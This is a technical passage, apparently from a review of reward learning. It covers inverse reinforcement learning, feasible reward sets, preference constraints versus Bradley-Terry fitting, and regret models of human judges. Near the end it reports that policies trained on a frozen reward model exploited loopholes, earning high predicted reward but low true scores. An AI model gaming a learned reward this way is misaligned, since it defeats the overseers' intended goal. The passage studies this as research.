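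The same settings also affect the estimated set. Lemma 3.2 in the paper requires a relaxation $\epsilon_x$ of at least $B(1+\gamma)\gamma^H$, or about 70. Increasing the largest $|v(s)|$ by 1 then adds 70 to the left side of the first constraint, and the other terms can offset at most about 0.12 of that. This forces $v$ to be almost zero, and the average absolute reward along the demonstrator's path can be hardly more than $\epsilon_g$, which is about 0.001 with 100 recordings and the typical tolerance. Scaling such a reward back up also scales up the demonstrator's possible shortfall. A smaller relaxation would leave a richer set, but the lemma would no longer apply.

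The proof also makes a minor technical error. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, as though the reward were fixed before the data were collected, but the learner chooses the reward after seeing the data. Requiring the inequality to hold for all rewards at once fixes this. The two sampling terms become larger but still shrink as $1/\sqrt N$.

### Actions the demonstrator never takes

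The more serious gap is that the recordings do not contain every action. In the two-place world where the demonstrator goes to B and stays there, a learner with infinitely many recordings of unlimited length would have exact estimates, and $\epsilon_x$ would be zero. One possible reward is (0, −1, −1, 0), which penalises both of the demonstrator's actions and gives zero for the two it never takes.

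The weighted rewards $u$ are −0.1 for A-go and −0.9 for B-stay. With $v(A) = v(B) = -10$, the constraint for A-go is $0.1 \times (-10) - 0.9 \times 0.1 \times (-10) \ge -0.1$, and the constraint for B-stay is $0.9 \times (-10) - 0.9 \times 0.9 \times (-10) \ge -0.9$. Both hold with equality. For A-stay and B-return, every term is multiplied by a share of zero, so the constraints reduce to $0 \ge 0$. The duality gap is $0.1 \times (-10) - (-1) = 0$, so the estimator accepts the reward even with a tolerance of zero.

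Under this reward, the demonstrator averages −1 per step, while a policy that always stays at A averages 0. Theorem 3.3 should rule out this gap. The policy that stays at A is in the comparison set for every $B$, because the convention for unvisited pairs makes all its ratios zero. With unlimited data the bound reduces to $\epsilon_g$, yet the demonstrator falls short by 1, which is half of the largest possible difference.

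The proof goes wrong at Lemma 3.1, which states that the original and rescaled flow equations agree for every occupancy measure. For staying at A, the original equations give the required starting shares, 0.1 for A and 0 for B, but the rescaled equations give 0 for both because all the ratios are zero. The linear program therefore excludes staying at A as infeasible and never compares it with the demonstrator. Kim, Zhang and colleagues cite Ozdaglar and colleagues for the proof of the lemma, but the earlier lemma defines the ratio $w$ so that $w$ times the data's share equals the policy's share. No such ratio exists when the data's share is zero and the policy's is not, so the earlier lemma assumes coverage. Setting the missing ratios to zero drops that assumption.

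The theorem holds only if the demonstrator spends some time on every state-action pair that a rival uses. We can either restrict the comparison to rivals that meet this condition or require the demonstrator to cover every reachable pair. Restricting the comparison makes the theorem true but sometimes trivial. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in each state, the only rival left is the demonstrator. With unlimited data, the estimator then accepts any rewards on the visited pairs, because the demonstrator's own values satisfy every constraint.

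The paper's experiments could not have exposed the problem, because their demonstrator covers all 20 pairs. It takes the better action with probability 0.52 and the worse one with probability 0.48, in an environment with random transitions. But taking the worse action this often leaves the demonstrator 0.048 short of optimal, since the true reward is 1.0 for the better action and 0.9 for the worse one. The typical tolerance is $0.01/\sqrt N$, so the true reward is outside the set unless it is scaled down.

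The erratic demonstrator from the two-place world, who makes the unusual choice 10% of the time, also takes every action in both places. The shares are 0.019, 0.171, 0.729 and 0.081. Under the reward (0, −1, −1, 0), this demonstrator averages −0.9 while staying at A still earns 0, so any tolerance below 0.9 rules the reward out. To include staying at A among the rivals, $B$ must be at least $1/0.019$, or 53. Recordings of a more reliable demonstrator show less about the alternatives. If the unusual choice becomes ten times rarer, $B$ must rise to 917, and keeping the same sampling error takes about 300 times as many recordings.

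### Other ways to get the missing information

Earlier theory avoided the coverage problem by letting the learner collect its own data. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues recast IRL in 2021 as the estimation of the whole feasible set, and *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) credits them with the first analysis of how many samples this takes when the learner can interact with the environment. They assumed a simulator that can try any action in any state on request. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, proves that with such a simulator, in tasks lasting $H$ steps, any method needs on the order of

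$$\frac{H^3 nk}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + n\right)$$

samples to estimate the set to accuracy $\epsilon$. Simply trying every pair equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. There is therefore little to gain from a cleverer choice of where to sample, at least in the worst case.

In 2022, David Lindner and colleagues dropped the assumption that the learner has a simulator. Their learner must reach states by acting in the environment, and it chooses its actions to find out more about the reward. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, estimate that this takes about $H^4n^2k/\epsilon^2$ episodes. They object to Lindner's measure of accuracy and construct pairs of problems that are at distance zero under it but have reward sets far apart under their own measure. Their exploration algorithm achieves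 a similar rate under this stricter measure.

None of this helps when the data are fixed. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that no amount of offline data can determine the feasible set if some actions never occur, since the set depends on where those actions lead. They instead estimate an inner set of rewards that are feasible wherever the unseen actions lead, and an outer set of rewards that are feasible for at least one possibility of where they lead. The true set always lies between the two, and no tighter pair can be learned from the same data.

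They work with tasks of fixed length, but the idea also applies to the two-place world. Suppose the learner knows that A and B are the only places and has seen only the perfect demonstrator. Each of the two unseen actions could lead to A, to B, or to a random choice between them.

| Reward (A-stay, A-go, B-stay, B-return) | Feasible in the real world? | Verdict from the recordings |
|---|---|---|
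| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Yes | Feasible |
| (−1, 0, 0, −1) | Yes | Feasible |
| (0.5, 0, 1, 0) | Yes | Undecided |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | No | Undecided |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | No | Not feasible |
| (0, −1, −1, 0) | No | Not feasible |

The last row is the reward that the linear program accepted. Under this reward, the demonstrator earns −1 on every step. Taking an unseen action once would earn 0 on that step, even if it changed nothing else, so the demonstrator cannot be optimal. The reward (0.5, 0, 1, 0) is undecided because the action called "stay at A" might lead to B, in which case the demonstrator could have collected 0.5 on the way to the same place.

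One recording of somebody staying at A would settle that case. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without such data, no reward in the inner set can give an unseen action more immediate reward than the demonstrator's action in the same state. A learner that requires certainty can therefore never conclude that the demonstrator gave up immediate reward for greater reward later. They point out that this brings reward learning close to behaviour cloning. A second dataset that explores other actions removes the restriction for any action it shows leading somewhere different.

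With finite data, the PIRLO algorithm also allows for errors in the estimated transitions. It shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer set so that, with high probability, the true set still lies between them. PIRLO is intended as a check on rewards produced by other methods, and has been used this way on highway-driving data with rewards that a person can interpret.

Zhao and colleagues handle missing data with a penalty. They describe each feasible reward by a value for every state and a slack for every action the demonstrator avoids, which correspond to the potential shaping and lowered rewards described earlier. For each choice of values and slacks, their algorithm computes the reward from the estimated transitions and subtracts the penalty. The penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times a state-action pair occurs in the data. For a pair that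 never occurs, the penalty is at its maximum, a fixed multiple of the task's length. Unseen actions therefore tend to get low rewards, whereas the linear program gives them zero.

Their guarantee measures error along the path of a chosen policy and requires on the order of $H^4n^2C/\epsilon^2$ recorded episodes. $C$ measures how well the dataset covers that policy, and it is infinite if the policy uses a state-action pair that never appears in the data. They also prove that when there are at least as many actions as states, no algorithm can have a much better dependence on the number of states.

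Kim, Zhang and colleagues object that this penalty makes the reward set non-convex, since it depends on the chosen values through a square root, so a linear program can no longer search the set. The objection is fair, but caution about unseen actions need not cost convexity. In a discounted problem with exact estimates for the recorded pairs, the inner set of Lazzati and colleagues is a polyhedron. For each unseen action $a$ in state $s$, the learner replaces the missing constraint with one for every possible next state:

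$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s') \quad \text{for all } s'.$$

In the two-place world, this adds four inequalities, which exclude (0, −1, −1, 0). The drawback is that the set then contains no reward that favours an unseen action in the short term.

More recent work has not closed the gap. *Reward Compatibility*, surveying the theory in January 2025, describes two offline approaches to the feasible set: the penalised rewards of Zhao and colleagues, and the inner and outer sets. The 2026 paper by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues refers readers to the 2024 linear-programming paper for sample-complexity bounds. The 2026 paper's algorithm for large problems enforces the value constraints only on recorded state-action pairs. The paper also suggests requiring a positive slack on pairs that no demonstrator visits, which would exclude the counterexample. However, that slack depends on where the unseen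 action leads, which a fixed dataset does not record.

### When is a plan based on the learned reward any good?

Even with full coverage, Theorem 3.3 bounds only the demonstrator's shortfall under the learned reward. It does not bound how poorly a policy chosen for the learned reward might do under the true one, which is what a user wants to know. Under the degenerate reward (0.9, 0, 1, 1.9), for instance, a planner loses nothing by staying at A. If the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 0), that plan earns nothing, while the demonstrator earns 9.

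Zhao and colleagues give two conditions under which planning with a learned reward is safe. The learned and true rewards must give similar values along the path of some policy that is nearly optimal for the true reward, and the learned reward must not exceed the true one for any pair. Under these conditions, the planner's true return is at least its return under the learned reward. Its return under the learned reward is nearly as high as the nearly optimal policy's, which is close to that policy's true return. The planner's shortfall is therefore small if each of these differences is small.

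The ban on overestimates is essential. Suppose the true reward is (−1, −0.5, −0.5, −1), so every action is penalized and the demonstrator chooses the smaller penalties. A learner that gets both visited pairs exactly right and fills in zeros elsewhere has (0, −0.5, −0.5, 0). A planner given this reward stays at A, with a predicted return of 0 but a true return of −10, whereas copying the demonstrator would give −5. If the learner instead fills in −1, the lowest reward allowed, the planner copies the demonstrator.

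The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues produces rewards that obey the ban with high probability, but the guarantee compares only rewards built from the same values and slacks. For each choice of values and slacks, the penalised reward is no higher than the reward computed from the exact transitions, and it is close to that reward on well-covered paths. One particular choice gives the true reward, but the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which one. Setting every value and slack to zero gives an estimate of the zero reward, and this satisfies the theorem as well as any other choice does.

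## Turning preferences into constraints on the reward

Demonstrations alone cannot distinguish the true reward from the zero reward, because the demonstrator is optimal under both. A judge's preference for one clip over another helps distinguish them, because the zero reward makes all clips equal. Kim, Zhang and colleagues turn each preference into a linear inequality on the reward, without assuming a formula for how people choose. They argue that this makes their method more robust than fitting the Bradley-Terry model. It is more robust when judges are more consistent than that model assumes, but it fails when their answers contradict each other or when they do not judge clips by total reward.

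### From a choice to an inequality

The learner first describes each clip by its discounted visit counts,

$$\psi(s,a) = \sum_{h\,:\,(s_h,\,a_h)\,=\,(s,\,a)} \gamma^h,$$

where the sum runs over the steps $h$ at which the clip takes action $a$ in state $s$. The clip's discounted total reward is the sum of $r(s,a)\,\psi(s,a)$, which is linear in the reward. If the judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2, the learner requires

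$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big(\psi^2(s,a) - \psi^1(s,a)\big) \le \epsilon_r.$$

A positive $\epsilon_r$ is a slack that lets the preferred clip be worse by up to that amount, while a negative $\epsilon_r$ sets a margin, requiring the preferred clip to be better by at least $|\epsilon_r|$.

In the two-place world, "stay at A, stay at A" has counts (1.9, 0, 0, 0) and "go to B, return to A" has counts (0, 1, 0, 0.9). A judge who prefers staying therefore contributes the constraint

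$$\text{A-go} + 0.9\,\text{B-return} - 1.9\,\text{A-stay} \le \epsilon_r.$$

The left side is −0.95 under the reward (0.5, 0, 1, 0) and 0 under (0, 0, 1, 0). With $\epsilon_r = 0$, both rewards satisfy the constraint, so this answer does not distinguish them. A margin of 0.1 excludes (0, 0, 1, 0).

If judges can say how strongly they prefer a clip, the margin can vary with the strength of the preference. Kim, Zhang and colleagues let the judge give a rating $y$ between −1 and 1 and require the preferred clip's reward to exceed the other's by at least $c|y|$. The user must choose $c$, which converts ratings into units of reward. Their simulated judges never gave a rating above 0.2 times the true difference in reward, so any $c$ up to 5 keeps the true reward in the set, but the corresponding limit for real people is unknown.

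Lazzati and Metelli compare this kind of constraint with the Bradley-Terry model's. If the judge prefers clip 1 with a known probability $q$, the model fixes the difference between the clips' total rewards at $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The inequality gives only the sign of the difference. Similarly, exact optimality gives inequalities, while the entropy model gives equations.

In practice nobody knows $q$, so the usual method chooses the reward that makes the recorded answers most likely. It maximises

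$$\sum_{\text{answers}} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\text{preferred}) - R(\text{rejected}))}}.$$

Soft constraints penalize a reward function that contradicts an answer to a preference query but do not rule it out, so the fitting procedure can trade off conflicting answers.

### A judge who never errs

If judges always choose the better clip, larger differences in reward always fit their choices better, so the likelihood method's estimates grow without limit. Theoretical work therefore bounds the size of the reward. Kim, Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which this bound leads to the wrong choice.

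Their example is a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the agent picks an action. The judge always prefers $a_3$ to $a_2$ and $a_2$ to $a_1$. Nearly all the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, a few are between $a_2$ and $a_3$, and none are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. The three fitted rewards must sum to zero, and their squares must sum to at most 1.

The bound limits how far apart the fit can place the rewards. Most of the questions compare $a_1$ with $a_2$, so the fit improves most by raising $a_2$ and lowering $a_1$, which leaves $a_3$ in between. With 100 questions about $a_1$ and $a_2$ and 10 about $a_2$ and $a_3$, the fitted rewards for $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are −0.79, 0.57 and 0.23. A planner then picks $a_2$, even though it lost to $a_3$ all ten times. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the ratio of questions is above $2e^3$, or about 40 to 1.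 Solving the problem exactly shows that 4.4 to 1 is enough.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) and Zhan and colleagues (2023) add pessimism to the likelihood method to handle limited data. The learner builds a confidence set around the fitted reward and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. Zhu and colleagues prove that the set contains the true reward with high probability if the judge follows the assumed model and the true reward stays within the bound. A judge who never errs violates the first condition. Pessimism then makes matters worse in the bandit, because $a_3$ appears in fewer comparisons than $a_2$ and receives a larger penalty.

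The constraint method needs only one question about each of the two pairs. The answers require $a_2$ to be worth at least as much as $a_1$, and $a_3$ at least as much as $a_2$. The method needs a strictly negative $\epsilon_r$ to ensure that the learner finds the best action. Kim, Zhang and colleagues conclude that any $\epsilon_r \le 0$ is enough, but at zero the rewards (0, 1, 1) satisfy both constraints and a planner could still pick $a_2$.

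The likelihood method fails here mainly because the bound is so tight. If the squares may sum to 25 instead of 1, the ratio must reach about 460 to 1 before the method fails. With no bound, the likelihood has no maximum, but any good enough fit ranks the actions correctly. Each answer that a reward contradicts adds at least $\log 2$ to the loss, so a fit with a total loss below $\log 2$ contradicts none.

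Kim, Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods in the simulated environment they used for demonstrations. The constraint method, with a margin of 0.01, improved faster than pessimistic likelihood as the number of comparisons grew. The simulated judge always chose the clip with the higher return, which is the best case for constraints and violates the likelihood method's assumptions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues later proved a related result about rankings of demonstrators. They constructed datasets that determine the set of feasible rewards as precisely as one likes, yet under every Bradley-Terry fit to these datasets, the truly optimal behaviour is suboptimal by at least a fixed amount.

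### Contradictory answers

Suppose judges label the same pair of clips both ways. Let $D$ be the total reward of one clip minus that of the other. The two labels require $D \ge -\epsilon_r$ and $D \le \epsilon_r$. If $\epsilon_r$ is negative, no reward satisfies both. If it is zero, the clips must have equal total reward.

The number of votes on each side makes no difference, so a vote of 99 to 1 has the same effect as a vote of 1 to 1. A Bradley-Terry fit to this pair, by contrast, sets $D$ to $\log 99$, or about 4.6, after the 99-to-1 vote and to zero after the 1-to-1 vote. Preferences can also contradict each other without a repeated question. If a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no reward meets a margin on all three preferences.

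A positive slack can keep the set from being empty only if it is at least as large as the biggest difference that any judge got wrong, so one careless answer can loosen every constraint. Like the tolerance for imperfect demonstrators, a positive slack also admits any reward that is scaled down far enough. In the bandit with a slack of 0.1, the rewards (0.1, 0.05, 0) reverse the judge's whole ranking and still satisfy both constraints. Kim, Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with a large $\epsilon_r$ and reducing it until the set becomes trivial or empty, but a single contradictory pair can determine the value at which that happens.

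A common remedy in machine learning is to give each comparison its own slack and minimise the sum of the slacks. The problem is still a linear program, and its solution now agrees with the majority. With a margin of 1, the 99-to-1 vote gives $D = 1$, but so does a 51-to-49 vote, for which the Bradley-Terry fit gives 0.04. To learn from vote counts how much better a clip is, we need some assumption about how mistakes depend on the difference in reward.

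### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

Theorem 4.1 of Kim, Zhang and colleagues concerns comparisons that the learner has not seen. Take a reward that satisfies the constraints from all $N_q$ recorded answers, and draw a new question and answer in the same way as the recorded ones. According to the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the recorded data, the chance that the new answer violates the constraint is at most

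$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N_q}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

With 1,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 3.9%.

The proof treats the reward as fixed in advance, the same mistake as in the theorem about demonstrations. It was easy to fix there, but here it changes the result a great deal. For example, a bandit might have a million pairs of actions, each with a left and a right option, and a judge who always prefers the left. If the learner asks about 1,000 random pairs, the resulting set includes a reward that favours the left action in those pairs and the right action in all the others. This reward satisfies all 1,000 constraints but predicts the wrong preference for at least 99.9% of new questions.

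A valid bound has to hold for every reward at once, and its cost depends on the number of state-action pairs, $nk$. A standard result in learning theory for linear rules replaces the bound with

$$\frac{2}{N_q}\left(nk\,\log_2\frac{2eN_q}{nk} + \log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

For the 20 state-action pairs in the simulation, 1,000 comparisons then guarantee only that at most 33% of new answers violate the constraint. Lowering that bound back to 3.9% takes about 12,000 comparisons, or about 240,000 on a ten-by-ten grid with 400 state-action pairs.

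Even this corrected bound would not guarantee a good policy, because it only limits the reward's error rate over the distribution of questions that the learner asks. If only 3% of the questions in the three-action bandit compare $a_2$ with $a_3$, a reward can misrank that pair, make the wrong action optimal and still meet the 3.9% limit. The theorem also assumes that some reward fits every recorded answer, which may not be true if the judges make mistakes.

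### What people judge in a short clip

So far, every constraint has assumed that a careful judge prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose the true reward in the two-place world is (0.5, −1, 1, 0), so the trip to B is now unpleasant. Going to B is still optimal, with a return of 8 against 5 for staying at A. But over two steps, "go to B, stay at B" earns $-1 + 0.9 = -0.1$, while "stay at A, stay at A" earns $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$. A judge who can see that going is the better decision chooses "go, stay" and contributes the constraint

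$$\text{A-go} + 0.9\,\text{B-stay} \ge 1.9\,\text{A-stay}.$$

The true reward violates the constraint, since −0.1 is less than 0.95. The learner therefore excludes the true reward even though the judge made no mistake. Only a slack of at least 1.05 would have kept it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the usual assumption the partial-return model and propose an alternative based on regret. The regret of a step is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the return the action gives up compared with the best action, where the stars denote optimal behaviour from then on. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and the probability of preferring a clip follows the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret in place of total reward. In the example, "go, stay" has no regret and "stay, stay" has a discounted regret of 0.57. A judge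 who uses regret therefore picks "go, stay" 64% of the time, compared with 26% for a judge who uses total reward.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Participants learned the rewards of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, then compared short clips of it. In the game, a van loses reward for each move, gains 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. On held-out answers, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the models typically assigned probabilities of about 57% and 54% to the answers people chose. The regret model is better, but neither predicts individual answers well. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences, while both models succeeded with large datasets.

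In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge clips. They showed some participants each clip's total reward or regret, and trained others to work it out themselves. For each model, the table gives the share of answers in which participants chose the better clip under that model, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

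| Intervention | Total reward: control, steered | Regret: control, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Figures shown with each clip | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
| Training in one game, judging in another | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |

The total-reward figures for the control groups count against hard constraints, because a constraint with zero slack assumes that people always pick the clip with the higher total. Between 40% and 51% of the control groups' answers did not match that assumption. Some of these may involve ties, which the constraint allows, but each of the others would exclude the true reward. Training helped, but about a quarter of answers still did not match after training in the same game. Changing only the question, to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", had a small but significant effect. The training and wording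 experiments had only nine or ten people in each group.

People's answers are also more informative if they reflect regret. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret determine which policies are optimal, whereas those based on total reward may not. Suppose a gamble wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability, and refusing it gives 0. Someone who consistently judges by total reward ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot detect a constant added to every reward. Such a constant doesn't affect which policy is optimal if all runs have the same length, but it can if reaching the goal ends the run. For example, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes it optimal to avoid the goal forever instead of reaching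 it quickly.

The regret model assumes that judges can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful for novices. Several later models make weaker assumptions about judges or describe their expectations differently. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models people as judging a clip by the reward so far plus the value they expect from its final state. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between total reward and regret that includes a version of the Q-function. Meta-Reward-Net (2022) also predicts preferences from a Q-function. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by how they expect it to continue.

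*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that if a learner mistakes regret for total reward, it learns the optimal advantage, $Q^* - V^*$, which is the negative of regret. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that maximising this function still gives an optimal policy. In the two-place example, the advantage is (−0.3, 0, 0, −2.8). It satisfies the constraint that excluded the true reward, and a planner that uses it correctly goes to B and stays there.

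An advantage function learned in one environment can mislead a planner in another. On the bad road, where attempts to reach B almost always fail, the advantage learned on the good road still penalizes staying at A but not trying to reach B. The planner keeps trying and gets a true return of about −8.3, when staying at A would have given it 5. The learned function depends on the condition of the good road, so it loses the main benefit of inferring a reward.

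Longer clips reduce the conflict between the two models. In the example, going to B has the higher total reward in clips of five or more steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories for this reason, although it is harder to tell from a judgement about a long trajectory which step made the difference.

The learner could also write its constraints in terms of regret, but regret depends on the optimal policy for each candidate reward. Knox and colleagues avoid planning again for each reward by estimating the optimal values from a library of policies prepared beforehand. Writing these constraints is easier if the demonstrator is optimal and visits every state, and the learner knows where each action leads. The values $v$ in the linear program are then the optimal ones, and the slack $\delta(s,a)$ is exactly the regret of taking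 $a$ in $s$, so the constraint that one clip has less regret than another is a linear inequality in $r$ and $v$.

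## Combining demonstrations and preferences

A learner with both kinds of data can impose both kinds of constraint on one reward. Kim, Zhang and colleagues take the intersection of the two sets:

$$\big\{(r,u,v) : (u,v)\in\hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{demo}}(\epsilon_g),\ \ r\in\hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{pref}}(\epsilon_r),\ \ u(s,a)=\hat d_e(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big\}.$$

The first set is the polyhedron estimated from the recorded demonstrations, and the second contains the rewards that satisfy every inequality from the judge's preferences. The last equation requires the same reward to be in both sets. All the constraints are still linear. The demonstrations are meant to keep the demonstrated behaviour close to optimal, and the preferences are meant to remove rewards that the demonstrations cannot rule out.

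### The overlap in the two-place world

Suppose first that the learner knows where every action leads, so that the demonstrations give the exact A and B inequalities. A judge prefers "go to B, stay at B" to "stay at A, stay at A", which adds

$$\text{A-go} + 0.9\,\text{B-stay} - 1.9\,\text{A-stay} \ge m,$$

where the margin $m$ (that is, $-\epsilon_r$) is zero or slightly positive.

| Reward (A-stay, A-go, B-stay, B-return) | Demonstration test | Left side of the preference test | Passes with $m=0$? | Passes with $m=0.1$? |
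|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 1, 0) | Pass | −0.05 | No | No |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | Fail | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Pass | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | Pass | 0 | Yes | No |
| (−0.9, 0, −1, −1.9) | Pass | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |

The reward (0, 1, 0, 1) gives 1 for every move. It passes the preference test because only the first clip contains a move, but it doesn't fit the demonstrations because its best plan is to move back and forth forever. The reward (0.5, 0, 1, 0) fits the demonstrations but fails the preference test, since most of the benefit of going to B comes after the clip ends. Among rewards of the form $(x, 0, 1, 0)$, the demonstrations allow any $x$ up to 0.9, and the judge's answer lowers that limit to 0.47. The values 0 and 0.4 both remain possible, and they still lead to opposite plans on the bad road.

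Requiring a strict margin rules out the zero reward but not the last reward in the table, which is also degenerate because all three behaviours average −0.9 per step under it. This reward consists entirely of potential shaping, which changes a two-step clip's total by $\eta(\text{start}) - 0.81\,\eta(\text{end})$. The two clips end in different places, so shaping alone can give one a higher total.

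The remedy is to compare clips that start and end in the same places. Both "go, stay" and "stay, go" lead from A to B. A preference for the first requires

$$0.1\,\text{A-go} + 0.9\,\text{B-stay} - \text{A-stay} \ge m,$$

which is the A inequality with a margin. At B, a preference for "stay, stay" over "return, go" does the same for the B inequality. With both margins in place, the demonstrator's behaviour is the only optimal one. (Where actions have random outcomes, shaping no longer cancels exactly within a single clip.)

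When the learner has only recordings of a demonstrator who never errs, the estimated demonstration set excludes no rewards, as explained earlier. Only the preferences then restrict the reward, and (0, 1, 0, 1) passes both tests. The clips could also provide transition data, since "stay at A, stay at A" records where A-stay leads. Kim, Zhang and colleagues' estimator doesn't use this data because it counts transitions only in the expert's recordings.

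More generally, with unlimited data, a second source helps only if it distinguishes rewards that the first cannot. Otherwise, it may still reduce the amount of data needed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes each source by the groups of rewards it cannot tell apart even with unlimited data. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward in a group gives the same result in the intended use.

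### A test on small random problems

Kim, Zhang and colleagues tested the combined method in the simulated environment described earlier, where the two actions earn 1.0 and 0.9. They ran 200 random problems at each sample size. They defined error as the sum of the absolute differences between two occupancy measures, one optimal for the learned reward and the other for the true reward. This error ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap.

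Every linear-programming method took two thirds of its trajectories from the expert. The demonstration-only version used the remaining third as examples of random behaviour and selected the reward under which the expert outperformed them by the largest margin. The combined versions instead had a simulated judge compare random trajectories. Adding preferences reduced the error, and graded ratings reduced it more than simple choices did. The linear-programming methods also generally beat a likelihood baseline. Because that baseline learned from demonstrations alone, the experiment does not test whether an intersection combines the two sources better than a joint likelihood would.

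The comparison between ratings and choices is also unfair. The ratings always favoured the better clip, while the choices came from a Bradley-Terry judge. The true rewards are so close together that the totals of two random clips typically differ by about 0.2, so the judge picks the better clip only about 54% of the time. If the judge guessed at random, 38 answers would give an even chance that only a constant reward fits them all. The small slack in the experiment allows other rewards, but mostly very small ones. Kim, Zhang and colleagues attribute the ratings' success to stricter constraints, but the absence of wrong answers could explain it equally well.

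These problems are also easier than they look. The same action is better in every state and gives more immediate reward, so the learner never has to recognise that an expert gave up immediate reward for more later. A policy that always chose the worse action would have the maximum error of 2 but lose only a tenth of the available reward. The results are reasonable evidence that preferences help with small, noisy datasets, but weak evidence about larger tasks or human judges.

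### Demonstrations first, then preferences

Researchers usually use demonstrations and preferences in turn. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this on nine video games. They first trained a policy to copy an expert, then collected judgements on pairs of 1.7-second clips and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to them. After that, they alternated between training the policy on the model's reward and collecting more judgements.

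In most runs, a program with access to the game's score made the judgements. The full schedule had 6,800 judgements, which would take a person about nine hours. Demonstrations took far less time; those for Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, came to 20 minutes of play. The last column below also includes automatic judgements that always ranked a demonstrated clip above one of the policy's early attempts.

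| Game | Expert's average score | Preferences only | Demonstrations and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Adding demonstrations to preferences more than doubled the score in Q*bert but lowered it in Enduro, where the trained policy easily beats the expert. Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration is hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policy made no progress with preferences alone. With demonstrations as well, it scored about 3,000 and 52,000, still well below the expert's 33,220 and 72,415. In Private Eye, adding preferences made the policy much worse than imitation alone unless Ibarz and colleagues also added the automatic judgements.

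In this method, the demonstrations mainly affect the policy. Throughout training, a penalty pushes the Q-values of the expert's actions above those of other actions, but the method doesn't require the expert to be optimal under the learned reward. When Ibarz and colleagues phased the penalty out, scores rose in Enduro and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. How long to keep the penalty therefore depended on how good the expert was.

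They also found that when they froze a successful reward model and trained a new policy on it, performance in three games fell far below that of the original run. The new policies had found loopholes that earned high predicted rewards but low scores. In the original runs, fresh judgements had corrected such loopholes as they appeared, which is impossible in offline learning from a fixed dataset.

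### A prior from demonstrations, then chosen questions

Bayesian methods keep a probability for every candidate reward. Palan and colleagues (2019) and Bıyık and colleagues (2022) used this approach for robots, as Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) recount in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*. Demonstrations supply the starting probabilities, and each answer then updates them:

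$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \propto P(r)\,P(\text{demonstrations}\mid r)\prod_{\text{answers}} P(\text{answer}\mid r).$$

The factors can come in any order, so later answers cannot erase the demonstrations.

Suppose (0.5, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) are equally likely after the demonstrations, and the judge again prefers "go, stay" to "stay, stay". A Bradley-Terry judge gives this answer 49% of the time under the first reward and 71% under the second, so the probability of the second rises from 50% to 59%. The intersection discards the first reward because, under it, the return of "go, stay" is 0.05 lower than that of "stay, stay".

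The learner can also choose what to ask. Comparing "stay at B" with "return to A" is useless here, because both rewards predict the same answers. Comparing four steps at A with four steps of shuttling is much better, because the judge picks staying 85% of the time under the first reward and 50% under the second. This approach requires someone to be available to answer while the learner works. Li and colleagues object to this requirement, and to the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of features selected in advance.

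### Demonstrations as rankings

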